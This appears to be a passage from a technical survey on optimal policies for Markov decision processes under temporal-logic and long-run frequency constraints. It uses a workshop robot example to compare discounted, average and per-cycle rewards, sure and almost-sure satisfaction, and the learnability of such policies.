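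A minimum frequency also allows long gaps by chance. A robot that leaves the workshop with probability 1/99 docks once every 100 steps on average, but about one gap in 160 lasts more than 500 steps. To prevent such gaps, the owner can add a deadline to the formula, using nested "next" operators to require another visit within 100 steps. The automaton then has to count to 100. The cycle with 98 steps of work already meets the deadline, so in this example the stronger guarantee doesn't reduce the reward any further.

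### Why discounting leaves no best policy

With discounted reward, by contrast, the robot can approach the best reward but not reach it. Let the robot start in the workshop with γ = 0.9. Working for ever earns 100 but violates GF dock. The reward after the first 50 steps is worth at most 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5, so a robot that works for 50 steps before its first trip earns at least about 99.5, however it behaves afterwards. Working for 100 steps first reduces the possible loss to less than 0.003.

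Yet no policy earns 100, even with unlimited memory. To earn 100, the robot would have to work at every step with probability 1, and then it would never dock. A trip that starts at step t lowers the discounted reward by 19 × 0.9ᵗ, and nothing the robot does later can make up for it. But trips don't affect the long-run average if they take up a vanishing share of the time. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (2026) studies requirements that must hold on every possible run, which can also make an optimum unattainable.

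If the robot has a deadline, such as docking at least once in every 100 steps, it can't keep postponing the trip, so a best policy exists. A long-run minimum frequency doesn't guarantee one, because the robot can still postpone its first visit and dock as often as required later.

The lack of an optimal policy matters little in practice, since even a memoryless robot that leaves with probability 0.001 earns 99.8. The larger problem is that discounting hardly distinguishes good long-run behaviour from bad. A robot that works for 50 steps and then shuttles uselessly for ever still earns 99.5.

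### Discounted reward with a temporal-logic formula

In *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) prefer discounting because an average can fail to reflect important behaviour early in a mission. They maximise expected discounted reward among policies that satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1, and assume that at least one exists.

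A single discounted occupation measure isn't enough for this problem. It gives almost no weight to late steps, on which a formula such as GF dock depends. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore use two measures:

1. They build the product MDP with a limit-deterministic automaton. The automaton's jump takes up a step in the product but no time in the real process, so they divide all later rewards by γ to cancel the extra discounting.
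2. They make a copy of the product with an added goal state. In the copy, each accepting transition leads to the goal with a fixed probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as before.
3. They describe behaviour in the copy by x(s, a), the expected number of times the policy uses each pair before it reaches the goal. A constraint requires it to reach the goal with probability 1.
4. They describe behaviour in the original product by the usual discounted measure y(s, a), which determines the reward.

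The copy works because a run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the goal with probability 1, since each of those transitions gives it the same positive probability of getting there. If a run might take only finitely many accepting transitions, it might never reach the goal.

Both measures must come from the same policy. In each state, the fractions x(s, a)/Σₐ x(s, a) and y(s, a)/Σₐ y(s, a) should therefore be equal, but this condition isn't linear. Kalagarla and colleagues avoid it by considering only deterministic policies. Like Velasquez and colleagues, they add a 0-or-1 unknown for each state-action pair to record whether the policy uses that action. For unused actions, both x(s, a) and y(s, a) must be 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme. The same unknowns can link further discounted measures to the policy, so a designer can also constrain other rewards with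 different discount factors.

Allowing only deterministic policies can greatly reduce the reward. For the robot with GF dock, the programme would again return pure shuttling, with an optimum of 0, although simple policies with a little randomness earn almost 100. Deterministic policies are enough to satisfy the formula, which is how Kalagarla and colleagues justify the restriction, but they may not earn the most reward while doing so. The restricted problem always has an optimum, even when the full problem has none, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

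Adding a counter to the robot's state again recovers most of the lost reward. With a counter that goes up to 50, the robot earns 99.9, but the integer programme has to cover a larger product.

In their case studies, the reward and the formula conflict less. In one, a robot on a small grid must reach one of several safe cells, stay there and avoid unsafe ones. The product has 30 states, and the programme found the part of the grid with the most discounted reward in less than 100 milliseconds. In the other, a robot must repeatedly check on a baby, return to its charger after each check, and avoid a danger zone. Its moves go sideways a fifth of the time, so it sometimes stays beside the baby for more than one step. This disturbs the baby, and the robot then has to notify an adult.

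The automaton for these rules has 57 states. On a 5 × 4 grid, the product has 1,140 states, and the programme took less than ten minutes. The robot received a reward of 10 for any action at the baby's location and 2 for actions elsewhere. When Kalagarla and colleagues lowered the reward for moving up to 1, the new policy moved up less often and still satisfied the formula.

| Grid | Reward at the baby's location | Unknowns that must be 0 or 1 | Time in seconds |
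|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 5,700 | 8.24 |
| 6 × 5 | 10 | 6,840 | 2.41 |
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 14,592 | 17.66 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 22,800 | 46.45 |
| 10 × 10 | 50 | 22,800 | 5,092 |

On the largest grid, changing one reward made the calculation take about 110 times as long, so model size is a poor predictor of solving time.

### Counting cost per visit instead of per step

Another way to discourage ever rarer visits is to divide the cost by the number of visits instead of the number of steps. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, introduced this criterion for tasks such as gathering and uploading data. The formula has the form GF π ∧ ψ, where π marks the places that complete a cycle, such as upload points, and ψ contains any other rules. The policy must satisfy the formula with probability 1 and minimise the limit superior of

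expected value of (total cost up to step N) / (number of cycles up to step N).

Every action has a positive cost. If the gaps between uploads grow without limit, so does the cost per cycle, even if the cost per step is as low as possible.

To apply this to the workshop robot, let each working step cost 1 and each step to or from the dock cost 11. The average cost per step is then 11 minus the average reward, so minimising it is the same as maximising the average reward. If each dock visit ends a cycle, the average cost per cycle ranks policies very differently.

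| Policy, starting in the workshop | Average reward | Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | Cost per dock visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | 10 | 55.3 | infinite |
| leave with probability 0.01 | 9.80 | 98.1 | 121 |
| work 50 times, then only shuttle | 0 | 99.5 | 22 |
| only shuttle | 0 | 0 | 22 |

Never working minimises the cost per cycle, because each working step adds 1 to the cost of the next visit. Minimising this cost is sensible when the visits are the purpose of the task, as with uploads, but it is the wrong criterion for a robot that earns its reward between visits.

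For policies that can always reach a π-state, Ding and colleagues show how to turn cost per cycle into the more familiar cost per step. They look at the process only when it visits π, and treat everything that happens between two visits as a single step with its expected total cost. Searching through all policies in this form would take too long, so they derive a condition that an algorithm can check state by state. If λ is the cost per cycle and h(s) measures how expensive it is to start in s, a policy is optimal when

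λ + h(s) = minₐ [ g(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) + λ × P(next state is not in π | s, a) ].

Here g(s, a) is the cost of the action. Without the last term, this would be the standard equation for cost per step. The last term cancels λ on steps that don't complete a cycle, so the equation counts λ once per cycle. For the robot, λ = 22 and h(dock) = h(workshop) + 11. Leaving the workshop satisfies the equation exactly, while working exceeds it by 1, the cost of the working step.

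This condition covers the cost but not the rest of the formula. Ding and colleagues use a dynamic programming algorithm to combine the two inside accepting MECs, but it finds an optimal policy only under restrictions they call heavy. Otherwise, the policy satisfies the formula but may have a higher cost than necessary.

### Alternating between the formula and the cost

In *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Svoreňová, Černá and Belta (2013) solve the problem without these restrictions. They first calculate the lowest possible cost per cycle, V, for each accepting component. To do this, they remove the states outside π one at a time and join every action that leads into a removed state with every action that leads out of it. This can take exponential time. They then choose which components to head for by treating V as the cost of entering each one.

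Inside a component, the policy proceeds in rounds. In round i, it first takes some number of steps kᵢ to reach an accepting state. It then follows the minimum-cost policy for at least i × kᵢ × g cycles, where g is the highest cost of any action. The first phase therefore adds at most 1/i to the round's average cost per cycle. The second phase must also last long enough for its own average to be within 1/i of V with probability at least 1 − 1/i. The round's average is then at most V + 2/i with at least that probability, and this bound approaches V as i grows.

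The robot example shows why the rounds have to get longer. Suppose a cycle ends with each working step instead of each dock visit, but the formula still requires GF dock. Working for ever costs 1 per cycle, and each dock trip adds 22. In round i, the robot can make one trip and then work 22i times, at an average cost of 1 + 1/i per working step. This average tends to 1 as i grows, but the dock visits become rarer. Minimising cost per cycle therefore prevents growing gaps between visits to π, but not between visits to other places that the formula requires the robot to revisit.

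Finite memory is enough if the minimum-cost policy passes through an accepting state. In that case, Svoreňová and colleagues omit the rounds and follow that policy forever.

In their case study, the best value can be approached but not reached. A robot moves among ten locations, doing jobs at one and reporting at a base. It must visit both infinitely often and do at least one job between visits to the base. It aims to minimise the expected cost from one job to the next. The best possible value is 40.5, but the policy that achieves it, which the robot would follow between reports, never visits the base. The algorithm of Ding and colleagues always gives a policy that returns to the base after each job, at a cost of 50.5.

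Svoreňová and colleagues simulated their policy five times for 100 rounds each. After the first round, the detour always took five steps, so the hundredth round could require 5,000 jobs or more. They shortened the rounds by moving on as soon as the average cost within a round fell to V + 2/i. Rounds then averaged 130 jobs, with a median of 14, and showed no sign of growing over time. The average cost after 100 rounds was 40.56.

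A much simpler policy, in which the robot reports after every hundredth job, would do nearly as well. Returning to the base adds 10 to the cost of a job cycle, so the average cost would be 40.6. The robot would only need to count to 100, and its owner would know when to expect the next report.

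## Do the constraints hold on each run or only on average?

The robot's owner wants it to keep returning to the dock with probability 0.9 and to spend a fifth of its time there. So far, "a fifth of its time" has meant an average over all runs, as in Křetínský's definition. The owner could also mean that the robot must spend a fifth of its time at the dock on every run, or on at least 90% of runs. These readings lead to different policies and rewards.

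| Requirement | Best average reward | Dock share on runs that go left | Dock share over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF dock on 90% of runs, dock share 0.2 on average | 7 | 2/9 | 0.2 |
| dock share at least 0.2 on each of at least 90% of runs | 7.4 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| dock share at least 0.2 on every run | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first two rows, the robot goes left with probability 0.9. The quarry runs never dock. Under the average reading, the runs that go left have to make up for this by docking 22% of the time, and they earn about 5.56 per step. Under the second reading, the quarry runs are exempt, so the runs that go left earn 6 per step and the average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4.

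The per-run requirement is therefore weaker here, although it sounds stricter. If ℓ ≤ θ/2, it allows 20ℓ(1 − θ) more reward than requiring the constraint to hold only on average. The difference disappears at θ = 1, when no run is exempt.

The average reading also allows frequent docking in some runs to make up for rare docking in others. The earlier mixture, in which 10% of runs dig, 50% work and dock ever more rarely, and 40% only shuttle, also earns 7 with an average dock share of 0.2. But only 40% of its runs spend at least a fifth of their time at the dock. An owner can rule out this mixture by imposing the first two requirements together and still get a reward of 7, because the policy in the first row meets both.

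### Reward from runs that break the formula

The quarry supplies 2 of the 7 units of reward, all on runs that violate GF dock, so a reward threshold of R = 7 does not mean that a robot obeying the formula earns 7. If reward counted only on runs that satisfy the formula, the robot would do best to go left every time and earn 6.

The owner can instead require the formula and the reward threshold to hold on the same runs, with P(GF dock and average reward ≥ R) ≥ 0.9. If at least 90% of runs must each satisfy both conditions and have a dock share of 0.2, R can be at most 6. The remaining 10% can still go to the quarry, so the expected reward can still be 7.4.

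Mixing the two kinds of requirement can raise the reward achieved on most runs while lowering the expected reward. Suppose the formula and the reward must hold together on 90% of runs, but the dock share only has to be 0.2 on average. The robot can then do nothing but shuttle on the other 10% of runs, so it needs to dock only a sixth of the time on the 90%, and R can be as high as 6⅔. The expected reward, however, falls to 6, because the robot earns no reward on the runs it spends shuttling.

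Separate probability requirements on two properties can be met even if no run has both. For example, a policy that tosses a fair coin in the hall gives P(GF dock) = 0.5 and P(average reward ≥ 15) = 0.5, but no run has both properties. If each had to hold with probability 0.8, at least 60% of runs would need both, and no policy could meet the requirements.

### Expectation and satisfaction

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) compares two ways of setting thresholds for several average rewards. Under the expectation semantics, the expected value of each average must reach its threshold. Under the satisfaction semantics, the probability that a single run meets all the thresholds must be at least a given value.

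A server for downloading files illustrates the difference. Each user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed, 416 kB per second, is useful to the administrator, who cares about the total amount of data. But no user downloads at that speed, and someone who needs at least 1,500 kB per second cares about the 20% chance of getting the fast connection.

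The expectation and satisfaction problems can both be solved in polynomial time, but their policies need different amounts of memory. For expectations, randomised policies with finite memory can reach any achievable set of values exactly. Memoryless policies may not even approximate these values, which contradicts a claim in earlier work. For satisfaction, reaching the thresholds exactly may take infinite memory, but memoryless randomised policies can get arbitrarily close.

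The robot that can charge at the dock shows why. If it has to be at the dock half the time on average, it can earn 5, as before, by tossing a coin once to choose between working forever and charging forever. If it has to be at the dock half the time on every run, this fails, and the robot has to alternate between ever longer blocks of work and charging to earn 5. A memoryless robot that leaves either place with probability η earns 5(1 − η), which approaches 5 as η shrinks.

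### One linear programme for both

A designer may want a good average and some protection against bad runs. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore maximise expected rewards subject to satisfaction constraints. For example, an investor could maximise the expected return while keeping the long-run return non-negative with probability 0.95. Another of their examples is a paid download service that promises an expected 10 Mbps, at least 5 Mbps on 95% of connections and at least 8 Mbps on 80%. The designer has to state these promises separately because the percentages differ.

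In their worked example, there are two rewards. Each must be at least 0.5 on at least 80% of runs, and the expected values must be at least 1.1 and 0.5. The process can settle in a place where it earns only the first reward, or in one where it can earn either, though not both in the same step. Every policy that meets the requirements needs three kinds of run:

| Share of runs | First reward | Second reward | Thresholds met |
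|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | both |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | first only |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | second only |
| average | 1.1 | 0.5 | |

The second reward has to be 0.5 on 80% of runs and 0.5 on average, but the policy can't simply earn 0.5 on every run. To raise the first reward, it has to accept less of the second on some runs and make up the loss on others. It also has to behave in two different ways, so it must remember which kind of run it has chosen.

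To find such policies, Chatterjee and colleagues extend the linear programme for expected rewards, on which Křetínský also built. They give each set N of thresholds its own long-run frequencies x_N(a) and switching probabilities z_N(s), which describe the runs that commit to meeting the thresholds in N. The balance equations hold separately for each N, and so does the equation that links switching to long-run frequencies. The travel phase and the expected rewards use the sums over all N. If reward i must be at least tᵢ on a share pᵢ of runs, the new constraints are:

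- for every MEC C, every N and every i in N, the sum of x_N(a) rᵢ(a) over the actions of C is at least tᵢ times the sum of x_N(a) over the same actions,
- for every i, the sum of x_N(a) over all actions and all sets N that contain i is at least pᵢ.

The first constraint ensures that each group of runs meets its commitment. This works because a policy can achieve any point in a MEC's polytope on almost every run. The second constraint ensures that the groups are large enough.

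For the robot with a dock share of 0.2 on 90% of runs, the runs split into two groups, those that commit to the share and those that don't. Committed runs can't be in the quarry, because they would need a dock share of 0.2 there. The committed group therefore has x(work) = 0.54 and x(leave) = x(return) = 0.18, and the other group has x(dig) = 0.1. The reward is 5.4 + 2 = 7.4.

The number of groups determines how hard the programme is to solve.

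| Satisfaction constraint | Time |
|---|---|
| one reward, or every threshold with probability 1 | polynomial |
| all thresholds together on the same runs | polynomial |
| each threshold with its own probability | polynomial in the MDP, exponential in the number of rewards |
| both kinds at once | the same upper bound, and NP-hard |

When all thresholds must hold together, two groups are enough, because a run that meets only some of them is treated the same as a run that meets none. When each threshold has its own probability, n thresholds give 2ⁿ groups. This separate version is easy to solve with three or four thresholds, but 30 would need about a billion groups.

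The proof of NP-hardness turns a logical formula with p variables into an MDP. The process cycles through the variables forever, setting each to true or false. Separate constraints require each of the 2p settings to have a long-run frequency of 1/p on at least half the runs. A run that keeps switching a variable between true and false can't reach this frequency for either value, so half the runs must settle on "true" for that variable and half on "false". A joint constraint then requires at least half the runs to make every clause of the formula true. If some assignment makes every clause true, half the runs can follow it and the other half can follow its opposite. Otherwise, the constraints can't be met.

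### The same requirement from every state

Operations researchers call a bound that must hold on almost every run a sample-path constraint. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* finds that it is equivalent to a bound on the expected average cost for some classes of MDP but not in general. When the robot has no formula to satisfy, a dock share of 0.2 on average allows a reward of 12, while the same share on almost every run allows only 6. For MDPs with several regions that the process can't leave, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* proves that if any policy meets the constraint, then for every ε > 0 some memoryless policy meets it and comes within ε of the best reward.

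*On constrained Markov decision processes* points out that sample-path constraints also avoid the conflict with Bellman's principle. When the dock share only had to average 0.1 across runs, the robot in the earlier example shuttled without working on runs that went left, to make up for the runs in the quarry. If every run needs a dock share of 0.1, the best plan from the hall is to go left and earn 8, and that plan is still the best once the robot reaches the workshop.

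*On Bellman’s principle with inequality constraints* (2012) restores a form of the principle for the expected version by letting the constraint change during the run. For the earlier robot, the required dock share would become 0.5 in the workshop and 0 in the quarry. *On Bellman’s principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) finds this unsatisfactory when the constraint is a safety guarantee, because the guarantee then depends on what has already happened. The objection seems right, since the robot in the quarry would be just as unsafe as before but would no longer violate the constraint.

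### Runs of probability zero

A requirement that holds with probability 1 can still fail on some possible runs. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) gives the example of a network that loses each message with probability p. If the sender keeps resending a message, the probability that the first k attempts all fail is pᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows, so the message arrives almost surely. But it doesn't arrive surely, because the network loses every copy on one possible run.

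A policy satisfies a formula surely if it satisfies it even when an opponent chooses the outcome of every random event, including the policy's own random choices. A robot that leaves the workshop with probability 1/4 at each step earns 6 and satisfies GF dock almost surely, but it could stay there forever. The cycle "work three times, visit the dock" also earns 6 and satisfies the formula surely, so the stronger guarantee doesn't reduce the reward in the original example. Křetínský's linear programme doesn't distinguish between these policies, because runs of probability zero don't affect any frequency.

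The guarantee becomes more demanding when the environment is random. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) minimises the expected average cost subject to a parity condition that must hold surely. The work is motivated by controllers that must be correct for every input but should use little power, or read few sensors, on typical inputs.

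In one example, a process can stay where it is for a reward of −1 per step, but it must visit a good state infinitely often. An attempt to reach that state succeeds half the time. The process can instead move to a place that satisfies the condition for ever, for a reward of −10 per step.

With finite memory, the process can count only up to some fixed number of failures before it gives up. Each time it sets out for the good state, it has a positive probability of failing that many times in a row. Since it has to set out again and again, it eventually gives up with probability 1, and its average cost is 10.

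An agent with infinite memory can become more patient over time. Suppose it stays put for a long time in round i and then makes up to 10 + i attempts. The probability that it ever gives up is at most 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + …, or 1 in 1,024, so its expected cost is at most about 1.009. More patience brings the cost closer to 1, but no policy reaches 1. To satisfy the condition on the run where every attempt fails, a policy must give up at some point on that run, so it gives up with positive probability.

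If the condition only has to hold almost surely, the process never needs to give up, and even a finite-memory strategy can bring the cost as close to 1 as desired. Almagor and colleagues show that the almost-sure version can be solved in polynomial time. The sure version is at least as hard as parity games, in which one player tries to satisfy a parity condition and an opponent tries to prevent it. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for these games, but they are in NP ∩ coNP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. The sure version is also in NP ∩ coNP, whether or not strategies are limited to finite memory.

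The algorithm for unlimited memory first deletes every state from which an opponent could force a violation. It then finds the end components whose highest colour is even, calculates the lowest average cost in each, and solves an ordinary MDP to choose which ones to head for. For finite memory, a component must also have a finite-memory policy that reaches a suitable even colour there with probability 1 and satisfies the condition even on the runs that never reach it. The starting component in the example has no such policy because of the run on which every attempt fails.

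### A fallback used ever more rarely

A designer can combine a sure requirement with a second formula instead of a cost. In *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017) require one parity condition to hold surely and another to hold with at least a given probability.

One of their examples can be restated with a robot that has two docks. The road to the main dock is open with probability 1/2 on each attempt, and the emergency dock is always open. On every run, the robot must visit docks infinitely often, but with probability 1 it must use the emergency dock only finitely often. In round i, it tries the main road up to i + 1 times and goes to the emergency dock if every attempt fails. Each round ends at a dock, so every run contains infinitely many dock visits. The expected number of emergency visits is at most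 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, so the probability of infinitely many is zero.

A robot that always allows ten attempts fails in one round out of 1,024 on average, so it uses the emergency dock infinitely often with probability 1. If the first requirement must hold surely, the probability of meeting the second is 0 with any finite memory but can be 1 with infinite memory. A small tolerance can't close this gap, though it can close the gaps in reward in the original example.

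Berthon and colleagues prove that these problems are also in NP ∩ coNP, for any probability threshold. Finite memory is enough if the second requirement is only to reach a target. Doyen and Guha study the version with two parity conditions, one sure and one almost sure, in games with an opponent. That problem is coNP-complete, but it is in NP ∩ coNP if either condition has a fixed number of colours, and solvable in polynomial time if both do. Their algorithm also constructs the policy, which switches between simple policies and follows each for longer and longer. They show that finite memory is enough when the almost-sure requirement is to visit some set infinitely often, as in GF dock. For arbitrary probability thresholds, the problem is solved for MDPs but still open for games.

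### Trying again, but not for ever

The robot with two docks can reach probability 1 because it can start a new round after using its fallback. In other problems, the robot eventually has to stop trying. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, by Takuto Yamauchi and Kenji Tei, gives an example in which a robot tries to get through a door that opens with probability 1/2 on each attempt, but a hard rule forbids it to keep trying for ever. If it tries up to N times and then stays where it is, it succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. Ten attempts give about 0.999, and allowing more attempts can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired. The probability can't reach 1 because the robot must eventually stop even if every attempt has failed.

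Berthon and colleagues' results on reaching a target fit this example. If the threshold is below the highest probability of reaching the target, the robot can follow the best policy for long enough and then switch to one that satisfies the hard rule on every run. If the threshold equals that probability, the algorithm needs another test, which the door example fails.

Yamauchi and Tei study games in which an opponent also makes choices. In their version of the example, the opponent decides whether the door opens at random or at once. The best value is 1 in both cases. If the opponent always chooses the random door, the robot can get arbitrarily close to 1 but can't attain it. If the opponent always opens the door at once, the robot achieves exactly 1 with a single attempt. This difference matters because a common way to solve such games is to fix the opponent's best policy and solve the resulting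 MDP. Yamauchi and Tei prove that the opponent always has a memoryless policy that preserves both the value and whether the robot can attain it.

Their complexity results are for deterministic finite-memory controllers and for Streett conditions, which are lists of rules of the form "if E happens infinitely often, so does F".

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can a controller guarantee a given probability? | coNP-complete |
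| Can a controller attain the best value, if nobody supplies that value? | Pᴺᴾ-complete |
| What exactly is the best value? | FPᴺᴾ-complete |

Pᴺᴾ is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it gets instant answers to NP questions and can base each question on earlier answers. FPᴺᴾ is the equivalent class for problems whose answer is a number instead of yes or no. Finding the best possible controller thus appears to be harder than finding one that guarantees a given probability, such as 0.999, so it is better to specify an acceptable probability when one is known.

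Attaining the best value can also take a lot of memory. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1/100, and the opponent can replace the whole task with a safe option worth 0.999. The robot can then guarantee at most 0.999, and to do so it must be ready to make 688 attempts. It needs a separate memory state for each attempt, because a deterministic controller that returned to an earlier state after a failure could keep trying forever.

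### Limits on every stretch of a run

A constraint on the long-run average does not limit how long a stretch of low reward may last, even if it holds on every run. Window mean payoff adds such a limit. It requires the average reward, counted from each step, to reach a threshold λ within L steps. The fixed version allows finitely many exceptions. The bounded version only requires each run to have some L that works.

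If the robot gets one point for each dock visit, a threshold of 0.01 and a window of 100 steps require it to dock at least once every 100 steps from some point on. A robot that docks less and less often fails this requirement. So does one that leaves the workshop with probability 1/99 at each step, because with probability 1 it will go more than 100 steps without docking infinitely many times.

*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) combines a lower threshold that every run must meet with a higher one that should hold with high probability. In one example, with windows of two steps, the process can stay in a state that surely meets a threshold of 1. It can also try to reach a state that meets a threshold of 5, but each failed attempt leaves a window in which the average stays below 1. Only finitely many such windows are allowed,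 so the attempts must eventually stop. The process can therefore meet the higher threshold with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1.

With a fixed window, the "probability 1" and "any probability below 1" versions both take time polynomial in the input size and the value of L, rather than its number of digits. With a bounded window, both are in NP ∩ coNP. This is no harder than checking the sure or the almost-sure requirement alone. But "any probability below 1" can need much more memory, because the controller has to count its attempts.

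### Which reading suits a safety requirement?

Constraining the average over runs makes sense when the constrained quantity can be shared between runs. For example, if docking draws on a maintenance budget for a fleet of a thousand robots, the owner can let some dock more and others less. But if robots dock to have their brakes inspected, the constraint should hold on each run, because docking one robot twice as often doesn't make another that never docks any safer.

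Requiring a dock share of 0.2 on at least 90% of runs leaves the other 10% unprotected. A second, lower threshold can protect them. If almost every run must also have a dock share of at least 0.1, the quarry is ruled out, and the best reward falls from 7.4 to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2. Chatterjee and colleagues' programme allows several thresholds for the same reward, so it can express both requirements directly. If long gaps between inspections are dangerous, the owner also needs a window or a deadline.

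For rules such as "never enter the ditch", it makes no difference whether they must hold surely or almost surely. A violation happens after finitely many steps, so any possible violation has positive probability. Gaba notes that the same is true of a fixed window that allows no exceptions.

Sure satisfaction and satisfaction with probability 1 differ for requirements such as GF dock, but only on runs to which the model assigns probability zero. The best reason to care about these runs is that the model may be wrong. Resending a message works if the network loses messages independently, but not if someone has cut the cable. A policy that satisfies the requirement on every run has a fallback for that case. But such a policy may not exist, and where it does, it may need unbounded memory or give up much of the reward. It therefore seems sensible to insist on sure satisfaction where a fallback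 exists and repeated failures may share a cause, and to accept probability 1 where failures are independent.

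## Can such a policy be learned when the probabilities are unknown?

All the calculations so far assumed known transition probabilities. In practice, the robot's programmer may have only a simulator, or the robot itself, and must find a good policy by observing the outcomes of actions.

For discounted reward, reinforcement learning can offer a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. The learner can calculate in advance, from ε, δ and the size of the MDP, how many samples it needs. After that many samples, it returns a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

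No such guarantee is possible for most temporal-logic formulas, because whether they hold can depend on events too rare to appear in the samples. Suppose the robot starts in the workshop, and one trip in a million to the dock ends in an inescapable ditch. Every policy then satisfies GF dock with probability 0, whereas without the ditch the robot could satisfy it with probability 1. Even with the ditch, a learner that tries "leave" 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no fall, so it can't tell the two cases apart. The ditch hardly affects discounted reward with γ = 0.9, because falls lower the robot's expected reward by less than 0.001 out of a possible 100.

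*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee exactly when it has a finite horizon, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. An example is a ∧ Xa, which requires a to hold for the first two steps.

They illustrate the problem with the formula F h, "eventually reach h", and two MDPs. In one, the first action leads to h with probability p, the second leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the other, the two actions swap roles. Until the agent sees a transition out of the starting state, it can only guess which action is right. With N samples, the probability of seeing such a transition is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which for any fixed N approaches zero as p does. The theorem applies even to a learner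 that can sample any action in any state.

A formula with a single deadline, such as "reach the dock within 100 steps", is learnable because its horizon is finite. The one-in-a-million ditch changes the probability of meeting the deadline by at most 0.0001. But "always reach the dock again within 100 steps" has no such horizon, because the first violation can come at any time.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved at about the same time that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas, such as "never enter the ditch", or for reaching a target. Long-run frequencies have the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues note that learners have no guarantee for average reward either, unless they know more about the environment. In the example, any chance of falling into the ditch, however small, lowers the highest possible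 dock share from ½ to 0. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) points out that adding a constraint doesn't help, because the constrained problem includes the unconstrained one as a special case.

Yang and colleagues list four ways around the limit. A learner can restrict itself to finite-horizon formulas, report a confidence interval that may be as wide as 0 to 1, rely on extra knowledge of the environment, or replace the formula with something easier to learn. Most of the methods below take one of the last two approaches.

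### A door that may never open

The ditch is a rare way out of what looks like an end component. A rare connection inside an end component can cause the opposite mistake. Wagner and colleagues give a small example of this in a later version of their work, which concerns visiting sets of states infinitely often. Their example can be restated for a robot in a new building.

From the hall, a quick route leads to a dock half the time and to a dead end otherwise. If the robot reaches this dock, it can stay there for ever. A second route leads to a workshop with a jammed door. Each attempt to open the door succeeds with probability β. When it succeeds, the robot moves to another dock, from which it returns to the workshop.

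If β is 0, the quick route is best and satisfies GF dock with probability ½. If β is above 0, however small, the robot can keep trying the door and satisfy the formula with probability 1. A robot that takes the quick route with probability r falls short of the optimum by (1 − r)/2 if β is 0, and by r/2 if it isn't. These two shortfalls add to ½, so at least one is ¼ or more. To guarantee a shortfall below ¼, a learner must find out whether β is 0.

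If β = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts all fail. If β is known to be either 0 or at least 0.001, about 3,000 failures in a row are enough to conclude that β is 0, with less than a 5% risk of error. Without such a lower bound, no number of failures is enough.

### LTL Constrained Planning

Voloshin and colleagues built an algorithm, LTL Constrained Planning, on this kind of knowledge. It needs a known lower bound b on every non-zero transition probability and a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Every step must also have a positive cost.

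Satisfying the formula takes strict priority over reducing cost. The algorithm then minimises J + λg, where J is the expected total cost before a run settles, g is the average cost per step afterwards, and λ sets their relative weight. J and g are averaged over only the runs that satisfy the formula.

The algorithm has three parts:

1. **Find the accepting MECs.** It samples each state-action pair of the product MDP about 1/b times, which is enough to reveal every possible transition with high probability. It then computes the MECs and keeps the accepting ones.
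2. **Plan inside each accepting MEC.** It looks for the policy with the lowest average cost, using the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, and keeps sampling until the remaining uncertainty is small enough. The final policy follows this cheapest policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks one of the MEC's actions at random, so that it keeps visiting the accepting states.
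3. **Plan the way there.** It treats the accepting MECs as destinations, each with an entry cost of λ times its average cost, and looks for the cheapest route. A run stuck elsewhere would add up costs for ever, so the algorithm caps the total at a level high enough to keep reaching a destination the first priority.

For the original robot with GF dock, the algorithm always goes left. With η = 0.01, the robot leaves the workshop with probability 0.005 at each step and earns 9.90 on average, compared with the unreachable optimum of 10. The algorithm can't send a tenth of the runs to the quarry or guarantee a share of time at the dock, because its objective can't include such thresholds.

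Voloshin and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs at most

1/b + (1/ε_V²) × [ |S|²V⁴ / (c_min² ε_φ⁴) + λ² Σᵢ |Aᵢ|² c_max² / (1 − Δᵢ)² ]

samples of each state-action pair. The permitted errors are ε_φ for the satisfaction probability and ε_V for the cost. |S| is the number of states in the product and |Aᵢ| the number in accepting MEC i. V is an upper bound on the total cost, and c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest costs of a step. Δᵢ approaches 1 if the process in MEC i takes a long time to forget where it started. The bound grows quickly as the errors shrink. Halving both of them multiplies the term with ε_φ by 64.

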